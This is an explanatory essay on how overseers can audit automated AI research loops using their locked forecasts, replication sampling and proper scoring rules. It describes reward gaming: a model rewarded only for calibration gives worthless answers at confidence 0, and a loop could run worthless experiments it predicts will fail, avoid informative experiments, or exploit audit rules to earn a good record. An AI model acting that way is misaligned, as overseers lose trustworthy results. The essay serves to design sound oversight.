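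An auditor wants to know how far to trust results that nobody has checked. With a fast loop, the auditor can simply check them all. Karpathy's loop keeps about three changes a night, and rerunning each one would take 15 minutes in total. When a rerun takes a day or more, the auditor has to choose, and the forecast record can guide the choice. Here is a sample rule, which the auditor applies to each version of the loop separately:

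| Record of the current version | Share of claimed results to replicate |
|---|---|
| Calibration alarm, or a Brier score worse than the running success rate's | All |
| No alarm, but fewer than 40 resolved forecasts | Half |
| No alarm, 40 or more forecasts, and a better Brier score than the running success rate's | One in five |
| The same, plus 40 replications that came out about as often as the loop forecast | One in ten |

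The percentages are judgement calls. The auditor should pick results at random after the loop has reported them, and have the loop lock a probability that each replication will succeed. These forecasts are better evidence than forecasts about the next training run because they are about the claims themselves. Under this rule, the loop that gave 40 changes a 0.7 chance each, of which 20 worked, would have all its results replicated until someone corrected its forecasts and the corrected ones proved accurate.

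Replicating one result in ten is enough to catch widespread errors but not isolated ones. If a fifth of the loop's claims are false, ten random replications will find none of the false ones about 11% of the time, and twenty will find none about 1% of the time. Anyone about to spend a lot of money on a single result should replicate it first, regardless of the loop's record.

A good record on quick, measurable outcomes may not carry over to other work. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to state its confidence in its answers. On the kind of question it had trained on, its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21. Another of their models, trained only to answer correctly, gave nearly every answer a confidence of 85% to 100%. It looked well calibrated on one of those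 six sets because it happened to get about 90% of the answers right. A loop that gives every prediction a probability of 0.9 would look just as well calibrated in a week when about 90% of them came true.

Some differences in accuracy can also appear only on questions that take longer to resolve. FutureSearch ran Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort through two sets of agent software. On questions 30 days ahead, the two were indistinguishable. At 60 days, one had a Brier score of 0.154 and the other stayed at about 0.145.

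A research loop also gets little practice at predicting slow outcomes. It may get a hundred five-minute results a night, but finding out whether a change still helps in a model a hundred times larger may take months, and whether the loop's explanation of the change is right may never be resolved. For claims like these, the auditor should start again at the "fewer than 40" row, however long the loop's record on quick runs. Resolving a few of them each month is worth the expense, because otherwise the loop will never have a record on them.

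### When a badly calibrated forecaster is still useful

If every run uses the same resources and every success is equally valuable, an overseer choosing which ten of a hundred proposals to run only needs forecasts that rank the proposals correctly. Subtracting 0.2 from every forecast does not change which ten are chosen.

In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic operations on a graphics chip. Automated searches write thousands of kernels and time each one on real hardware, which is slow. The researchers had language models forecast how much faster each of 480 kernels would run than a reference version, by spreading probability over eight ranges of speed. They then compared the fastest of each model's top-ranked kernels with the fastest kernel overall. The table averages this comparison over budgets from 1%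 to 50% of the kernels.

| Forecaster | Share of the best speedup found | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Flash | 93% | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 0.48 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83% | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 80% | 0.40 |

The worst-calibrated model was the best at finding fast kernels, and the best-calibrated model was the worst at this. An auditor shouldn't trust any of these models' stated confidence, but someone with limited GPU time should pick Gemini.

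Calibration starts to matter when the overseer combines the forecasts with other numbers. The loop whose 0.9s come true 80% of the time and whose 0.5s come true 20% of the time ranks its proposals correctly by their chance of success. But if it gives one change a 0.9 chance of a gain of 1 and another a 0.5 chance of a gain of 3, the second has the higher expected gain according to its forecasts (1.5 against 0.9), while the first does according to its record (0.8 against 0.6). Calibration also matters when the overseer must decide whether any proposal is worth the resources it needs, or wants to accept a confident forecast without running the experiment.

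A good overall ranking doesn't guarantee good picks. In one setting that Wang and colleagues studied, the aim was to make a model run faster. Claude Opus 5, given past results, ranked the candidates much better than a simple method that copied the most similar past experiments (a rank correlation of 0.88 against 0.62), and its average error was about a tenth as large. Yet when each chose three candidates out of 16, Opus fell short of the best available gain by an average of 2.5 tokens per second, and the simple method by only 1.6. An overseer should therefore grade an allocator on how much gain its choices miss, which requires running a random sample of the rejected proposals. The grading also has to continue through the run, because Ji and Ding's judge got worse at ranking proposals late in a loop.

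Khan and colleagues also used a forecaster in a real search. One model proposed four times as many kernels as usual, and a version of GPT-OSS-20B trained partly on the Brier score chose which quarter of them to time on the hardware. With the same number of measurements, this search found faster kernels than an ordinary search on three of six tasks and did about equally well on a fourth. It ended 5% and 7% behind on the other two, where the searches came close to their final results within the first few steps, so the forecaster had little room to help.

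### Rewarding a model for its forecasts

Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers gives a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model has no reason to admit doubt. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence q along with each answer, and subtracted the Brier score from the reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²,

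where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several paragraphs.

| What the reward covered | Accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Correctness and log score | 59.5% | 0.07 |
| Brier score alone | 0% | 0.00 |
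| Brier score alone, training only the analysis and stated confidence | 62.0% | 0.08 |

Adding the Brier score fixed most of the overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. In the fourth row, a model rewarded only for calibration learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which is a perfect forecast when the answer is worthless. A research loop could similarly run worthless experiments and correctly predict that they would fail.

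The combined reward prevents this because, as shown earlier, an honest forecaster with a chance p of success then earns p² on average. The log score gives no such protection. The expected reward becomes

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is −0.19 at p = 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. An honest attempt is the better choice only if its chance of being right is above about 65%.

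Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The model almost always declined to guess with the log score, but with the Brier score it guessed and was right 34% of the time. But on HotpotQA, the log-score model never collapsed into declining to guess, so the risk seems to depend on how often the model is unsure.

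The general condition is that the bonus for success must be at least as large as the most that a success can cost, compared with a failure, at the same forecast. For the Brier score, that difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1. For the log score it has no limit, so no finite bonus is large enough. (If the overseer keeps forecasts between 0.001 and 0.999, the limit is 6.9 and a bonus of 7 will do.)

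This condition matters for research loops because most of their experiments fail. With a bonus of only 0.5, the expected reward is 0.5p − p(1 − p), which is negative for every p between 0 and 0.5. At Karpathy's success rate of about 3%, almost every honest proposal would earn less than a deliberate failure.

### Training on real outcomes since 2025

Later work trains models on real-world events. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3-32B with the log score on 5,120 already resolved questions about news events. They gave it only articles published before each forecast date. On 293 Metaculus questions, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and halved its calibration error. A model seven times its size scored 0.211. The untrained model was hardly better than a constant forecast of 0.5, so part of the gain may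 have come from correcting gross overconfidence. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents on live events with the Brier score and reports gains over eight consecutive days of training.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained the model GLM-4.5-Air to search for evidence as well as to forecast. They had it forecast each event on several dates before the outcome and graded every forecast against that outcome. Their version of the Brier score adds up the errors over all possible answers, so it runs from 0 to 2. The model's score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark, where giving every answer the same probability scores 0.771, and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. The trained model was better both at finding evidence and at turning it into probabilities.

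Ye and colleagues also show how a routine training step can undermine a proper score. GRPO, a common training method, samples several forecasts of the same event and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version then divides by the spread of the group's scores. Suppose an event has a 0.7 chance and the sampled forecasts cluster around 0.7. Small differences between forecasts change the Brier score more than twice as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. Dividing by the spread therefore shrinks the training updates most when the event doesn't happen, and by Ye and colleagues' formula the model learns as if the chance were 0.84. Once its forecasts reach 0.84, the target moves to 0.93, and so on towards certainty. In their tests, dividing by the spread made the probabilities worse but barely changed how often the model's top answer was right, so a team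 that tracked only accuracy would miss the problem.

Luck can mislead training too. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise whatever happened. If a poorly supported forecast of 0.95 comes true, training reinforces the reasoning behind it. The effects of luck tend to cancel out over thousands of events, but a research loop may have only a few hundred outcomes.

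None of these models chose the events it forecast or could affect how they turned out. Khan and colleagues also used one model to write the kernels in their search and another to forecast them. The successes are good evidence that outcome rewards can produce better forecasters, but they don't show that it is safe to reward a loop for forecasting experiments that it designs and runs. The model that learned to give worthless answers is more relevant to that question.

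### A second target

Smith objects that grading predictions from outside would probably not improve them, and would create "a second optimized proxy" with no guaranteed link to the quality of the work. Smith didn't try rewarding the agent for its predictions, and bases the argument on the first proxy, the score that the agents were already trying to raise. In one run, the program's result on a separate benchmark rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699, while its score on the training metric kept climbing. If a direct measure of the program's performance can keep rising while quality falls, a measure of how well the agent predicts that performance surely can too.

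A loop rewarded for accuracy also has a reason to avoid experiments with uncertain results, which would teach it the most. On average, an experiment with a 50% chance of success provides one bit of information, while one with a 95% chance provides about 0.29 bits. The loop has less reason to avoid long shots, since an honest forecast of 0.03 has an expected Brier score of only 0.029. The experiments most at risk of being avoided are those whose results a competent researcher can't predict.

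One reply is to use the score only for audits, not for training. This removes the direct pressure, but an overseer can still optimise the score by accident. Smith took programs that agents had written in single attempts and picked the one with the highest training score from larger and larger samples. In one of two collections, the chosen program got worse on the separate benchmark as the sample grew, although no agent had learned from any score. An overseer who tries fifty prompts and keeps the one with the best forecasting record is selecting on the score in much the same way. A loop that knows about the sample rule for replications also has something to gain from a good record, which is one reason to always check some results.

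Keeping the score out of training gives up some calibration, though perhaps not much. Damani and colleagues trained a separate model to judge whether the first one's answers were right. Its confidence was off by 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, compared with 0.03 and 0.21 for the model trained on both rewards. Using a separate judge also requires running a second large model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* calls for comparing the two approaches with the same data, model and computing budget, which would help settle whether training the loop itself is worth the risk.

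Scoring a loop against a baseline is a weaker remedy, though it does stop the loop from gaining much by predicting obvious failures. If the baseline always forecasts a 3% chance of success, an honest loop gains 0.0009 from a certain failure and, on average, 0.22 from an experiment with a 50% chance. But it gains 0.94 from a certain success, so it does best by making small, safe improvements whose results it already knows. If the baseline is instead a fresh copy of the model, the loop scores about zero on an experiment that neither can predict, rather than losing 0.25. The loop is then no longer penalized for exploring, but it still scores higher on familiar ground, where its notes give it an advantage over the copy.

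Rewarding discoveries separately can work well if the reward depends on the size of the gain. If only success counts, a certain but trivial gain earns as much as a breakthrough. Suppose the loop's reward is the size of the gain minus its Brier score. With honest forecasts, an experiment with a 10% chance of a gain of 20 has an expected reward of 2 − 0.09 = 1.91, and a certain gain of 1 has a reward of 1, so this reward favors the long shot, as it should. The expected Brier penalty for an honest forecast never exceeds 0.25, so it can change the choice only between experiments whose expected gains differ by less than that.

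The overseer can shrink the distortion further by multiplying the Brier score by 0.1. For any given experiment, honest forecasts still have the best expected reward, however small the multiplier is. But a smaller multiplier weakens the signal for learning to forecast, and noise in the gains may obscure it. The reward for discoveries is also still a proxy. Smith's objection applies to it in full unless the reward comes from a measurement that the loop hasn't been optimising, such as a fresh holdout.

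Training a separate forecaster avoids most of these problems. The forecaster can learn from the forecast record with a proper score while a different reward governs the proposals, as in Khan and colleagues' search. If the forecaster also chooses the runs, its reward should be calculated using the random runs and weights described earlier.

### What the record costs

Writing down a probability adds few tokens to an answer. In Damani and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, answers from the model trained only for correctness averaged 92 tokens. The model trained on both rewards averaged 113 when told to state its confidence only as a number, and 249 when it also wrote an analysis of its doubts. The analysis reduced the calibration error from 0.09 to 0.03.

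Forecasts cost more when the forecaster does a lot of research or thinking. FutureSearch pays about $1 per forecast because its agent reads dozens of web pages. At that rate, forecasts for Karpathy's loop would cost $100 a night. The choice of reward also affects how much a model writes. When Turtel and colleagues trained one model with five different proper scores, the versions averaged between 363 and 2,692 tokens per forecast, and the one that wrote the most had the worst Brier score.

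A record that the agent keeps rereading is the larger danger. Smith's full scientific method used about 111 million tokens per run, compared with 7 million for a loop with a minimal prompt. Only about 4% of the tokens were the agent's output, and most of the cost came from rereading its accumulated context. A forecast stored outside that context adds no tokens to later turns unless someone chooses to show it to the agent.

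Forecasting adds little delay. One of Khan and colleagues' training rewards made each forecast 18 seconds slower, but waiting for outcomes takes much longer, especially for training. Ye and colleagues got 3,965 training tasks from 1,028 events by forecasting on several dates. A loop with week-long experiments could similarly lock one forecast when it has an idea, another when it has finished the code and a third after a small pilot. All three would share one outcome, so an auditor shouldn't count them as three independent results.

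Runs done only to resolve forecasts can be the largest use of compute in grading. For Karpathy's loop, rerunning one experiment in ten takes 50 minutes a night. The experiments that Wang and colleagues collected used an average of about 65 GPU-hours each, and those on teaching a model to code used about 400. Adding a tenth to the coding experiments would have meant 15 more runs and some 6,000 GPU-hours. With runs that large, an overseer might resolve two or three rejected proposals a month and accept a much weaker test, or try the rejected proposals on a smaller model, which takes less compute but may give results that don't hold at full size. Some of the extra runs will also turn out to be improvements, and all of them give the loop more results to learn from.
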